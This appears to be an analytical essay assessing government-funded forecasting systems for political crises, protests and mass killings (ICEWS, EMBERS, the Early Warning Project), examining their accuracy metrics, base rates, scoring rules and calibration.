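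Lockheed Martin's team passed. According to a DARPA chart that Schrodt reproduces, the team's combined forecasts beat the targets for rebellion, insurgency, ethnic or religious violence, and an index of how intense a country's worst crisis was. The chart also lists the combined forecasts as more accurate and precise than any single model. It doesn't include domestic political crises or international crises among the successes.

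Schrodt reports a partial retest with different event data, from a public collection called GDELT. It used random forests and forecast six months ahead:

| Crisis | Test years | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellion | 2005–2006 | 67% | 87% | 91% |
| International conflict | 2005–2006 | 66% | 65% | 92% |
| Ethnic or religious violence | 2007–2008 | 84% | 75% | 98% |
| International conflict | 2007–2008 | 64% | 92% | 95% |
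| ICEWS benchmark | 2005–2006 | 80% | 75% | 80% |

All four tests beat the benchmark for accuracy easily, but three of them fell well short on recall.

The main problem is that all three targets reward forecasts that a crisis already under way will continue, so a rule could pass DARPA's test without forecasting a single change. For example, 25 countries over the eight quarters of 2005 and 2006 make 200 observations. If there were an insurgency in 50 of them, and four insurgencies started and four ended, a rule that always forecast the same as last quarter would be wrong eight times, once for each start and each end. Its accuracy would be 96%, and its precision and recall would both be 92%. With a lead of two quarters, it would make up to twice as many errors, but its accuracy would still be at least 92% and its precision and recall at least 84%.

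The project was much worse at timing individual events. According to a press report quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Political Models vs. Current Events*, O'Brien's article shows that the modellers forecast the right quarter for four of 16 rebellions, upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence, and the right year for nine. A system with 80% recall cannot have missed three quarters of all crises, so presumably these 16 were new crises and the high overall score came largely from crises already under way. With only 16 events, the 95% interval around the 25% hit rate runs from about 7% to 52%, which is still far below 80%.

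A civil-war model from the same project has a fuller record of its onsets. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, fitted it to monthly data and tested it on months they had held back. In simplified form,

log odds of conflict = country's own constant + effect of recent events + effect of regime, child mortality and other traits

The test data had 286 country-months with conflict and 1,781 without. The AUC was 0.98. At a threshold of 50% the model flagged 199 of the conflict months, with only 33 false alarms. But just four of the 286 were the first month of a new conflict, and the model gave those four the following probabilities:

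| Country | Conflict began | Probability for that month |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.044% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.037% |

None of the four onsets reached the threshold. Lowering it to 5% would have flagged Senegal and Nigeria, but with 163 false alarms. Onsets are such a small part of the test that they hardly affect the AUC. If the model had ranked all four below every peaceful month, the AUC could still have been 0.986.

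The country's own constant probably explains much of this. It captures which countries tend to be at war, which helps greatly in forecasting that a war will continue. But a country that was peaceful throughout the training years gets a low constant, which only an enormous number of reported clashes can outweigh. The forecasts for Libya and Syria barely moved even in the month after fighting began.

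Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the model did worse in this period than its overall scores suggest. They also present it as a large advance on Fearon and Laitin's 2003 model, which had an overall AUC of 0.65 when they used it to forecast the years 2000 to 2009. That comparison is unfair because the older model's test counted only the 40 onsets of those years and used 1999 data to forecast up to ten years ahead.

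### Forecasts of leaders losing power

Some of the same researchers later forecast a much rarer event, irregular leadership change, in which a leader takes or loses power in breach of the country's rules or conventions through a coup, revolt, mass protest or assassination. Beger and colleagues counted 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014 in about 26,000 country-months, a base rate of 0.17% a month. The Political Instability Task Force funded the work, which drew on ICEWS event counts.

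The method splits the forecast in two:

probability of a change this month = probability that the country is at risk at all × probability of a change this month if it is at risk

Slow-changing variables such as income go into the first factor, so that Sweden doesn't get the same baseline as Mali. Event counts, which change from month to month, go mostly into the second. Beger and colleagues built seven models of this kind, each on a theme such as protest, finance or the spread of unrest from neighbours, and averaged them with weights based on how accurate and how distinctive each had been. Two models received nearly all the weight, with 68% for the one on spreading unrest and 29% for the one on internal conflict. A monthly version of the task force's 2010 model got 0.6%.

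On test data from May 2012 to March 2014, the combined forecast had an AUC of 0.84. Its accuracy was 99.2%, slightly lower than that of a forecast that never warned, because only eight of the 3,772 country-months had an irregular change. At the threshold the researchers chose, recall was about 25%. About half the warnings fell within six months of an irregular change.

To get a six-month forecast they combined six monthly ones: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₆). These were the highest in the first forecast and in one made early the next year:

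| Rank | April–September 2014 | January–June 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ukraine, 28% | Burkina Faso, 5.8% |
| 2 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, 19% | Egypt, 5.5% |
| 3 | Yemen, 10% | Ukraine, 4.4% |
| 4 | Egypt, 7% | India, 3.8% |
| 5 | Thailand, 6% | Somalia, 3.8% |
| 6 | Guinea, 5% | Afghanistan, 3.5% |
| 7 | India, 4% | Nigeria, 3.0% |

Ukraine topped the first list, but its president had already fled in February 2014. India's place on both lists is odd because its governments change through elections. It may just reflect how many protests and clashes the press reports in such a large country.

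The successful forecast was for Thailand, where the army seized power on 22 May 2014. The researchers announced the same day that they had predicted the coup, in a post on their blog Predictive Heuristics, *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014). The version of the forecast in that post ranked Thailand fourth, at about 9%. The forecast used data only up to March, and the task force had received it on 8 May, two weeks before the coup. However, the public first saw the list after the coup, and by the researchers' own definition Thailand had already had an irregular change on 7 May, when a court removed the prime minister.

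A reader of the post asked whether 9% meant a 91% chance of no such change. Beger agreed, but replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate and that the ranking mattered more than the probabilities. The ranking was good, but the "50 times" compares a six-month forecast with a one-month base rate. Over six months the base rate is about 1%, so Thailand's risk was about nine times the average, or six times with the later figure. The reader also doubted that one hit at 9% proved much and suggested checking what had happened in all 20 listed countries, which is the right test. The probabilities on the later version of the list add up to about 1.2, so the forecast implied roughly one irregular change among the 20 countries, which Thailand alone would account for.

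The forecast for January to June 2015 failed on Yemen, where President Hadi resigned in January and fled the country in March. The group ran the forecast after the resignation, but on data that ended in December, and it ranked Yemen 33rd of about 150 to 160 countries. The seven countries in the published table were meant to account for half of all irregular changes, and the top 32, which Yemen missed by one place, for three quarters.

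Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) explains why Yemen, ranked third in mid-2014, later dropped. The researchers found that it kept a high rank only if they left out the newly added data from the 1990s, used the previous year's models and kept some suspicious values for the share of Yemenis excluded from power. The source for that variable ended in 2010 at zero, and software had filled in the later years with values around 0.2. Yemen dropped when the researchers carried the zero forward instead, which seemed more defensible, so its high rank in 2014 was partly an accident. The event counts lifted Yemen to ninth place for September 2014, when Houthi rebels took the capital, but it soon fell back.

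Low probabilities are normal for events this rare. The researchers' AUC on held-back data was consistently in the high 0.8s, but they wrote that they were only starting to "scratch the surface when it comes to precision". They saw no obvious fix, because with so few events, a change that corrects the forecast for one case can easily be overfitting.

Delays also limited the forecasts' usefulness. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) reports that the group issued new six-month forecasts every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks after each forecast period had begun. That is quick for a statistical model, but too late to warn of a coup in the first few days.

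### Later use of the system and its data

*Prediction versus Explanation?* (Predictive Heuristics, 2013) points out that ICEWS covered only Asia at the time of the 2011 Arab uprisings, which critics in the press faulted it for missing. The Office of Naval Research later took over the funding from DARPA, and parts of the system moved into planning software at US Strategic Command. By 2013 ICEWS was producing monthly forecasts for the whole world, six months ahead.

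Lockheed Martin later offered the forecasting component as iCAST, which had more than 80 models, covered 167 countries and had a claimed accuracy above 90%. The hypothetical rule that repeats last quarter's situation scores 96%, so iCAST's claimed accuracy is not evidence that it can forecast new crises. AFCEA's *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from a military communications association, reports that analysts using ICEWS flagged a possible political crisis in Paraguay three months before its president's surprise impeachment in June 2012. Judging how impressive that was would require the full list of countries flagged that spring.

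The event data reached a much wider group than the forecasts did. A public version appeared on Dataverse, an online archive for research data, on 27 March 2015, which let academics outside the project build and test forecasting models on the same kind of data. A post republished by the NYU Center for Data Science estimates that the investment in ICEWS roughly equalled the US National Science Foundation's total spending on research in international relations and comparative politics over the same years.

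## EMBERS, daily forecasts of protest in Latin America

EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) forecast protests by city and day, whereas ICEWS forecast crises by country and month. A team led by Virginia Tech built EMBERS for the Open Source Indicators programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. "Open source" here means publicly available information, such as news, tweets and exchange rates. According to Reed's *Open Source Indicators Project*, the programme ran from April 2012 to March 2015 and began with three competing teams. Virginia Tech says its contract was worth over $15 million.

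From November 2012, EMBERS emailed IARPA about 40 warnings a day for ten Latin American countries, without human review. A separate organisation scored these live forecasts, which numbered in the thousands. Conditions were favourable, however, because IARPA picked Latin America partly for its early use of social media and its fairly reliable newspapers, as programme manager Jason Matheny explains in AFCEA's *Open Source Intelligence Offers Crystal Ball Capability*.

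### From public data to a warning

*'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) defines civil unrest as people protesting against the government or another large organisation over specific policies, issues or situations. The definition includes strikes but excludes crime for private gain, such as a gang stopping buses to extort money from their owners. A march against the government's failure to control the gang would count as civil unrest.

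Each warning gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability. On 27 December 2013, for example, EMBERS gave an 87% chance of a protest in Quito, Ecuador, on 4 January, by an ethnic group over energy and resources. A protest of that description took place on 2 January.

Five models produced the warnings:

- The planned-protest model looks for announcements. It searches news, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence. It ignores tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.
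- The volume model is a logistic regression on daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates, ICEWS event counts and the use of Tor, software that hides people's identity online.
- Dynamic query expansion starts with a few words such as "protest", finds tweets that contain them, adds the most distinctive terms from those tweets and repeats until the list settles. In Venezuela it picked up protests over a shortage of toilet paper.
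- The cascades model measures how a topic spreads between Twitter users and forecasts protests for the next day.
- The baseline model ignores current news. It repeats any combination of place, reason, group and weekday that occurred at least twice in the past three months.

A final step merged the results and discarded duplicates. If two warnings differed only by a day or two, it treated the later one as an update. It filled in missing details from past protests and sometimes moved an implausible forecast to a more likely city nearby. It also predicted how well each warning would score and suppressed those with the lowest predicted scores. Suppressing more warnings raised the most common quality score from about 2.25 to 3.2 out of 4, but EMBERS then missed more protests.

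### Matching warnings to protests

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, did the scoring. Its analysts read newspapers and compiled a monthly list of actual protests, the "gold standard report". A warning could match a protest on the list if

- both were in the same country,
- EMBERS sent the warning at least a day before a newspaper reported the protest, and
- the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart.

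An optional, stricter version also required the two places to be within 300 kilometres of each other.

Each match got a quality score from 0 to 4, the sum of four scores for date, location, type of event and group. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, work through a match from Brazil:

| | Warning | Actual protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March 2013 | 8 March 2013 | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
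| Location | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
| Type | Unrest, over jobs and wages, peaceful | Unrest, over housing, peaceful | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
| Group | Education | Education | 1 |
| Total | | | 3.09 |

EMBERS sent this warning on 3 March. Lead time is counted to the first press report, which came on 9 March, so it was six days. The protest took place on 8 March, which left only five days to prepare. Under this rule, even a warning sent after a protest would count if no newspaper had reported the protest yet.

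EMBERS gave this warning a probability of 100%, and the scoring counted it as correct, with a match score of 3.09. The score seems high, because the warning had the wrong town, day and reason, and may well have concerned a different protest.

A warning can often match several protests, so the scoring pairs each warning with at most one protest and chooses the pairs that maximize total quality. In a country with two recorded protests a day, about 30 protests fall within seven days of any given date, so the procedure can select the most favorable pairs from many candidates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried a version that kept warnings and protests in chronological order. It produced fewer matches and lower quality, though EMBERS still beat a simple benchmark.

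### Results by country

Ramakrishnan and colleagues report all the scores below except the last column, the number of warnings per protest. That number is the hit rate divided by the precision, because each match pairs one warning with one protest.

| Country | Quality (0–4) | Lead time (days) | Hit rate | Precision | Warnings per protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 3.20 | 10.4 | 100% | 55% | 1.8 |
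| Brazil | 3.39 | 11.8 | 100% | 45% | 2.2 |
| Chile | 2.85 | 6.3 | 82% | 89% | 0.9 |
| Colombia | 2.86 | 7.9 | 59% | 94% | 0.6 |
| Ecuador | 2.59 | 8.4 | 100% | 77% | 1.3 |
| El Salvador | 2.85 | 10.6 | 100% | 69% | 1.4 |
| Mexico | 3.00 | 8.3 | 100% | 71% | 1.4 |
| Paraguay | 3.27 | 8.6 | 65% | 100% | 0.7 |
| Uruguay | 3.05 | 8.8 | 100% | 46% | 2.2 |
| Venezuela | 3.01 | 6.0 | 84% | 73% | 1.2 |
| All | 3.11 | 8.9 | 82% | 69% | 1.2 |

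In seven of the ten countries, either the hit rate or the precision is 100%, meaning that every protest was matched to a warning or every warning to a protest. Brazil's precision of 45% was the highest possible with 2.2 warnings per protest, and Paraguay's hit rate of 65% was the highest possible with so few warnings. Hit rate and precision therefore mostly reflect how many warnings EMBERS sent, and they are not comparable with those of the models of war and instability. EMBERS also has no false-alarm rate or AUC, because nobody counted the days and cities without a protest.

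The quality score is more informative, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared it with the score of a benchmark that issued warnings at the rate protests had occurred over the previous three months. From September to December 2013, EMBERS averaged about 3.2 and the benchmark 2.5. When the score used distance instead of matching place names, the averages were about 3.4 and 2.9. EMBERS was clearly better, but the benchmark achieved most of the same score using only recent protests. EMBERS's own baseline model, which also forecasts only from past protests, scored 3.0, higher than the planned-protest model's 2.76.

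The probabilities EMBERS gave its warnings were slightly less accurate than a single fixed probability would have been. They scored 0.76, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Giving every warning a probability of 69%, the share that turned out to match a protest, would have scored 0.79. Warnings with higher probabilities did match protests more often.

EMBERS improved over the programme, as Muthiah, Butler and colleagues report:

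| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (days) | 3.9 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 7 |
| Quality | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Probability score | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

EMBERS missed IARPA's quality target in all three years but easily met the one for lead time, because organisers often announce protests weeks ahead. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Capturing Planned Protests from Open Source Indicators*, checked 288 protests and found advance notice in the media for 225 (78%). Forecasting such a protest mainly means finding the announcement and working out which city and which "Friday" it refers to. This is useful, and hard to do in several languages at once, but it doesn't require a theory of why people protest.

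Most of the announcements were in the news rather than on social media. When Muthiah, Butler and colleagues removed social media from the system, precision rose by 79% and lead time by 30%, but the hit rate fell by a third.

### Brazil in 2013 and Venezuela in 2014

In June 2013 a small rise in Brazilian bus fares set off protests that grew to involve millions of people. PBS's *The Inevitability of Predicting the Future* credits EMBERS with accurately predicting them, but Muthiah, Butler and colleagues list the start of the wave among the system's misses. Once the protests were under way, EMBERS did forecast that they would multiply, spread to other cities and draw in the general population. The protests were already international news when it sent a warning for Fortaleza, the day before about 5,000 protesters clashed with police there near the stadium hosting a football semi-final.

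EMBERS did better in Venezuela. Protests there began in January 2014, after the murder of a former Miss Venezuela, and grew in February, when students joined after an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal. EMBERS detected some of the first calls to protest around San Cristóbal and correctly forecast that the protesters would come from the education sector and that the protests would turn violent. It also closely tracked the jump in the daily number of protests across the country.

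Muthiah, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to planning. Venezuelan protesters announced their plans, while the Brazilian protests were largely spontaneous. In March 2014 the planned-protest model alone caught 69% of Venezuelan protests, with a precision of 99%. Its average lead time was 2.9 days, enough to close an embassy but not to arrange mediation. One published warning, for a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February, was based on an article from the day before, by which time people had already died in the protests.

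Some later misses came from simple text-processing problems. Around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Rousseff in March 2015, and EMBERS forecast the start of the protests but not their surge. The team had recently switched to new date-reading software and had simply translated its Spanish rules into Portuguese, so the planned-protest model missed many announcements. In Mexico, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest on 1 December 2014 but not its size or the cities involved, partly because it didn't recognize the hashtag #1Dmx as a date.

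### Ordinary protests and unusual waves

Matheny told Goodman (2015), in *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter*, that EMBERS was nearly perfect at predicting that events would happen but was still working on the details. Predicting that a protest will happen is not much of an achievement in countries that together have hundreds a month. Governments and aid agencies abroad have little reason to act on an ordinary strike or march, but they would want to know about a wave of protests that might bring down a government or end in a massacre. Such waves are rare. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues count 17 Latin American presidents who resigned or were impeached under pressure from demonstrations between 1985 and 2011, or about one every 19 months.

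Muthiah, Butler and colleagues tested EMBERS on unusual protests. They sorted protests by country, group and type, and used the previous three months to calculate how many to expect of each combination. They called a combination surprising if the actual number was more than five standard deviations from the expected number. Thirteen cases qualified, including Brazil in June 2013 and Venezuela in February 2014. EMBERS forecast a larger share of the protests in these cases than the three-month benchmark did.

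The benchmark was bound to do badly because it assumes that protests continue at their recent average rate, and the test includes only cases that departed from that rate. A rule that repeated last week's number would have been a fairer benchmark, because it too would have followed each wave once it had begun. The test also gives credit for forecasting protests late in a wave, so Brazil in June 2013 can count as a success. And it leaves out any surge that EMBERS forecast but that never came. In February 2015, for instance, EMBERS overestimated the number of truckers' protests in Colombia. Judging how well the system warns of unusual waves would require a record of every week in which it forecast a surge and what happened next, which neither of the main papers on EMBERS provides.

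The EMBERS researchers doubt that the hardest cases, spontaneous protests, are predictable. They write that these protests come from long-standing anger and a trigger, such as a video of police brutality, and that it is difficult to tell which events will act as triggers. Models of nonviolent uprisings based on slow-moving conditions can identify countries where anger might erupt, but not the week when it will.

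### Later research and the use of protest forecasts

More recent studies have used better data but haven't closed this gap. Bundeswehr University Munich's *Publication of the research paper* (2025) describes a study that used edits to 48 Wikipedia pages per country, on topics such as elections and human rights, to predict monthly protests in 93 autocracies. The edits had considerable predictive power, both alone and combined with data on past protests. This is encouraging for countries where organisers cannot safely announce a march, but predicting protests by month is still not the same as predicting an uprising. Scholz (2025), in *Predicting Protest Escalation by Exploiting Short-Term Dynamics*, used 22,479 images from 13 periods of protest to try to predict how protests develop once they have started. The short-term signals improved the forecasts only marginally. Oswald (2026), in *Listening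 to the Digital Pulse of Dissent*, reviews research that uses Google searches and Wikipedia data and is optimistic about both, but accepts that mass protests often still seem to come without warning.

Results from Latin America may also not carry over to more fragile states. EMBERS expanded to the Middle East and North Africa in 2014. In 2015 Scott Miller of Raytheon BBN, which built some of EMBERS's social media models, told Goodman that the predictions for the region "are not there yet".

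Matheny hoped the forecasts would support humanitarian missions, embassy security and travel alerts. Muthiah and colleagues' preprint of *EMBERS at 4 years* reports that analysts in several branches of the US government used them. Some asked for as many warnings as possible and sorted them by hand, while others wanted only the most reliable ones, often to study a single country or test a hypothesis. But Goodman found in 2015 that agencies were "not concertedly acting" on the predictions, although more than a dozen received regular updates. None of these accounts mentions a mediator, an aid shipment or a deployment that followed from a warning.

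The government facing the protests has a more obvious use for such forecasts. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that it could address a grievance before people take to the streets. Muthiah, Butler and colleagues acknowledge that it could also abuse the forecasts, especially if it is not democratic. A foreign agency would need to know which use to expect before telling that government the date and city of a predicted protest and the group involved.

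## The Early Warning Project's forecasts of mass killing

The Early Warning Project, a joint effort of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, tries to forecast mass killings. Every year since 2014, it has ranked the world's countries by their risk of a new mass killing.

### What counts as a new mass killing

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) defines a mass killing as an armed group deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in the same country within a year because they belong to a particular group. The killers can be soldiers, rebels or militias, and the victims can belong to almost any category of people. In one recorded episode, the victims were Filipinos accused of using or selling drugs. The project doesn't forecast genocide itself because there have been too few genocides for a model to learn much from, as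 *Why We Assess Risks of Mass Killing Rather Than Genocide* explains.

The project doesn't count killings across borders, which excludes Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilians and the war between Israel and Hamas. It also doesn't count the escalation of a mass killing already under way as a new onset. A country with an ongoing mass killing can have another onset only if a new armed group starts killing on this scale or an existing one targets a different group of victims.

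The rule about escalation excludes many deaths from the ranking. Africanews (2026) reports that attacks aimed at civilians killed nearly 76,500 people in 2025, and that sieges and massacres in and around El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, killed about 60,000. The project dates the mass killing in Darfur by the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a militia at war with Sudan's army, to 2023, so the ranking did not cover the 2025 killings as a new event. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) notes that the museum warned in May 2024 of an imminent risk of genocide in North Darfur, but separately from the model.

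### How the model ranks countries

The project's first lists combined three models and covered only mass killings by states over a one-year period. *A New Statistical Approach to Assessing Risks of State-Led Mass Killing* (2014) reports that the best of the three, a random forest, had an average AUC in the low 0.80s in retrospective tests. Since the 2017–18 edition, the forecasts have covered two years and included mass killings by non-state groups.

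The current model is a logistic regression on more than 30 variables, using data going back to 1960 for countries with more than 500,000 people. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a handout for the 2025–26 edition, lists the variables, which include population, infant mortality, region, recent coup attempts, battle deaths, past mass killings and bans on political parties.

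With so many variables and so few onsets, an ordinary regression would fit accidents of history. The project uses a version called elastic net, which picks the coefficients that minimise

error on past onsets + λ × [α × sum of |coefficients| + ((1 − α) / 2) × sum of squared coefficients]

Everything after the first plus sign is a penalty on large coefficients. λ sets how heavy the penalty is, and α divides it between the two sums. The sum of absolute values pushes the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the model. The sum of squares shrinks the remaining coefficients and spreads the weight among variables that measure similar things.

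Staff then enter the latest year's data and rank the countries by the resulting probabilities. They regard the top 30 as high risk.

A single expert rating can noticeably change a country's forecast. Bangladesh ranked 13th for 2024–25, with a 4.9% risk of mass killing. If the experts had rated its political killings as systematic and approved by top leaders, it would have ranked 6th, with a risk of 8%.

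Small changes to the model can greatly change a country's ranking. South Sudan rose from 86th to 18th in one year, although its data had hardly changed, and the Early Warning Project attributes the jump to minor adjustments to the model. A year later South Sudan was out of the top 30 again. The project tests the stability of its rankings by refitting the model to slightly altered historical data. The project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killing 2022–23* (2022) reports that the 19 highest-ranked countries of the previous edition consistently stayed in the top 30 in this test. But the test wouldn't detect instability caused by adjusting the model itself.

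### What India's 7.5% means

The 2025–26 edition, published in December 2025, ranks Burma, Chad and Sudan highest among 168 countries. India is fourth, with a risk of 7.5%. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that this is the highest risk of any country without an ongoing mass killing.

The Early Warning Project estimates that there is about a 1 in 13 chance of a new mass killing beginning in India in 2025 or 2026. That is nearly five times the risk of the average country, which was 1.6% in the previous edition, but a new mass killing is still unlikely.

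The model used data for 2024, and nearly half of the two-year forecast window had passed by the time the list was published. If no mass killing had begun by then, the remaining risk was lower still, at only about 4%. The project had moved to two-year forecasts partly to give officials more time to respond, but late publication uses up much of that time.

The forecast also doesn't identify who might kill whom, or where in India, a country of 1.4 billion people. India's size is probably one reason for its rank, because the threshold is 1,000 deaths whatever the population. That is less than one person in a million in India and about one in 14,000 in Guinea, which ranked 10th.

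An official could reasonably respond to a figure like 7.5% by commissioning a study of which Indian groups and regions are in danger, the kind of follow-up the project recommends for high-risk countries. The figure alone is too low and too vague to justify anything as costly as sanctions.

At the previous edition's average two-year risk of 1.6%, 168 countries would have 2.7 onsets of mass killing in two years. India accounts for about 3% of that total. The 2024–25 report describes the model's total as similar to the historical rate, but the rate it gives, 1.4% of countries a year, would produce 4.7 onsets in two years.

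### Hits and false alarms in the top 30

In the project's retrospective tests, about two-thirds of the countries that later had a new mass killing were in the top 30, according to the 2024–25 report. A list of 30 countries drawn at random would have included 18% of them.

The report's accuracy section gives no matching figure for false alarms, but one can be estimated. If there are 2.7 onsets in two years and the top 30 countries account for two-thirds of them, or 1.8, then about 28 of the 30 have none. At the higher historical rate, about 27 have none. A listed country is still about nine times as likely to have an onset as an unlisted one.

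Mollie Zapata, a research manager at the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's genocide prevention centre, told the museum that the countries at the very top of the list are rarely surprising, but that the next tier can draw needed attention. The list's practical value therefore depends largely on how well it ranks countries that officials aren't already watching.

### Onsets since the first list

The project recorded seven onsets of mass killing from 2015 to 2023. The table lists each with the country's rank in an early edition of the forecasts or, for the later onsets, in an earlier edition that is not always the one immediately before.

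| Onset | Killers and victims | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2015 | State forces; Oromo | Outside the top 10 (2015) |
| Burma, 2016 | State forces; Rohingya | 1st (2015) |
| Philippines, 2016 | State forces; people accused of using or selling drugs | Outside the top 30 (probably 2016) |
| Burkina Faso, 2019 | Islamist militants; civilians seen as pro-government | Outside the top 10 (2018–19) |
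| Ethiopia, 2020 | Ethiopian and Eritrean forces; Tigrayans | Outside the top 10 (2018–19) |
| Burma, 2021 | State forces; opponents of the military junta | Outside the top 10 (2018–19) |
| Sudan, 2023 | RSF; non-Arab groups in Darfur | 9th (2018–19) |

The project's clearest success was Burma, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) ranked first the year before the mass killing of the Rohingya began in 2016. The clearest miss was the Philippines, which is absent from an early top 30 that Giving Compass reposted without a date. Burundi's sixth place on that list suggests that the ranking was based on data from 2015, when Burundi's political crisis began.

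Sudan's onset depends largely on the project's definitions. The RSF had been the main perpetrator of the mass killing in Darfur that began in 2003, with varying support from the army. When the RSF and the army went to war in April 2023, the project reclassified the RSF as a non-state group and recorded a new onset, though much the same force was attacking much the same communities.

At least four of the seven onsets took place in countries that already had a mass killing under way: both of Burma's, Ethiopia's in 2020 and Sudan's. Foreign governments hardly needed a model to know that these countries were dangerous. Burkina Faso had no recorded mass killing before 2019. It had ranked 16th in 2015, a useful warning but one that came four years before the onset.

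The Early Warning Project often recognises the start of a mass killing late. It backdates each onset to the first year in which the campaign killed more than 100 civilians, and when the evidence is unclear it assumes that nothing has changed. Its *State of the World* for 2020 found no new mass killing that year, but *State of the World* (2022) dated the one in Tigray to 2020. The project recorded the mass killing in Burkina Faso only in 2024, five years after it began. Until then the model had treated Burkina Faso as having no history of mass killing, and correcting this was a main reason the country rose from 29th to 6th.

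Redating the start of a mass killing can also undo a forecasting success. In *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015), Jay Ulfelder, who worked on the models, wrote that they had ranked Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan among the riskiest countries before mass killings began there. The project now dates the start of the mass killing in Nigeria to 2009, well before its first list.

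Chad may be another success. It ranked first on the 2024–25 list and had no ongoing mass killing at the end of 2023. In the 2025–26 edition, it ranks above India. If India has the highest risk among countries without an ongoing mass killing, the project must have recorded one in Chad since the end of 2023.

### Stated risks and observed onsets

To check calibration, one can multiply each edition's average risk by the number of countries and compare the result with the recorded onsets. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* (2018) and *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020* both give an average risk of 2% to 3% across 162 countries, and the 2022–23 edition gives less than 2%.

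| Edition | Onsets implied | Onsets recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 3.2 to 4.9 | 1 (Burkina Faso) |
| 2019–20 | 3.2 to 4.9 | 2 (Burkina Faso, Ethiopia) |
| 2022–23 | Fewer than 3.2 | 1 (Sudan) |

The stated risks look too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more. But the table contains only three separate onsets, since Burkina Faso's falls in two of the windows. Even if the 2018–19 forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the chance of seeing at most one onset would be between 5% and 17%.

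The 2022–23 total also depends on two borderline decisions. The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* for 2022 says that Ethiopia and Mali came close to new onsets that year. In Ethiopia, reports conflicted over how many people had been killed and by whom. In Mali, several armed groups had each killed hundreds of civilians, but apparently none had deliberately killed more than 1,000. Counting both countries would raise the total from one to three, about what the forecast implied. Both would also have been hits, since Ethiopia ranked 5th and Mali 24th.

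The highest probabilities are just as hard to check. Eight countries had a forecast risk above 10% for 2018–19, with the Democratic Republic of the Congo highest at about one in four, and none had a recorded onset in that period. If the forecasts were accurate, there would still be no onset in any of the eight up to about a third of the time.

### Two models of genocide

Barbara Harff's 2003 model grew out of the Political Instability Task Force. It estimated which countries already in a war or regime collapse would go on to genocide or politicide, which the task force's 2010 model could not do for a case like Rwanda. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned?* (2011) re-evaluated Harff's model with more than ten years of new data and found that it needed adjustments to give usable forecasts. After adjusting it to cover the whole course of an instability episode, Hazlett questioned two of its warning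 signs, an earlier genocide and the ethnic character of the ruling elite. The Early Warning Project nonetheless used a version of Harff's model as one of the three models behind its first lists.

The Atrocity Forecasting Project, an Australian group, also forecasts genocide and politicide, but for all countries. In a retrospective test on 1988 to 2003, its model caught ten of 11 onsets and wrongly flagged 21% of the country-years without one. With only 11 onsets, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from 59% to almost 100%, so the model may not be better than the Early Warning Project's, which caught two in three. A shorter list of the riskiest 5% of countries, about eight each year, would have caught six of the 11 onsets, and roughly one warning in 20 would have been right. Goldsmith and Butcher (2017), who assessed the group's forecasts for 2011 to 2015, see great potential benefits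 if the list is short enough for officials to monitor.

### What US law asks of officials

The Global Fragility Act of 2019 requires the president to choose priority countries and regions for a ten-year strategy against conflict, based on US security interests and on indicators of violence or fragility. The act names a country's rank on the Early Warning Project's list as one example of such an indicator, but it does not require the president to choose a country because of its rank or probability.

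In 2022 the Biden administration chose Haiti, Libya, Mozambique, Papua New Guinea and five countries in coastal West Africa as priorities under the Global Fragility Act. These choices didn't follow the Early Warning Project's ranking closely. Pakistan, which topped the list for the third time in a row, was not chosen, and Haiti ranked only 59th in the 2023–24 edition. The difference is defensible because the Act covers many kinds of fragility besides the mass killing that the project forecasts.

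The Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act, signed in January 2019, requires the president to report to Congress each year on countries at risk of atrocities, including the groups in danger and the likely scenarios. It also requires training for diplomats posted to such countries. It does not require officials to use a statistical ranking.

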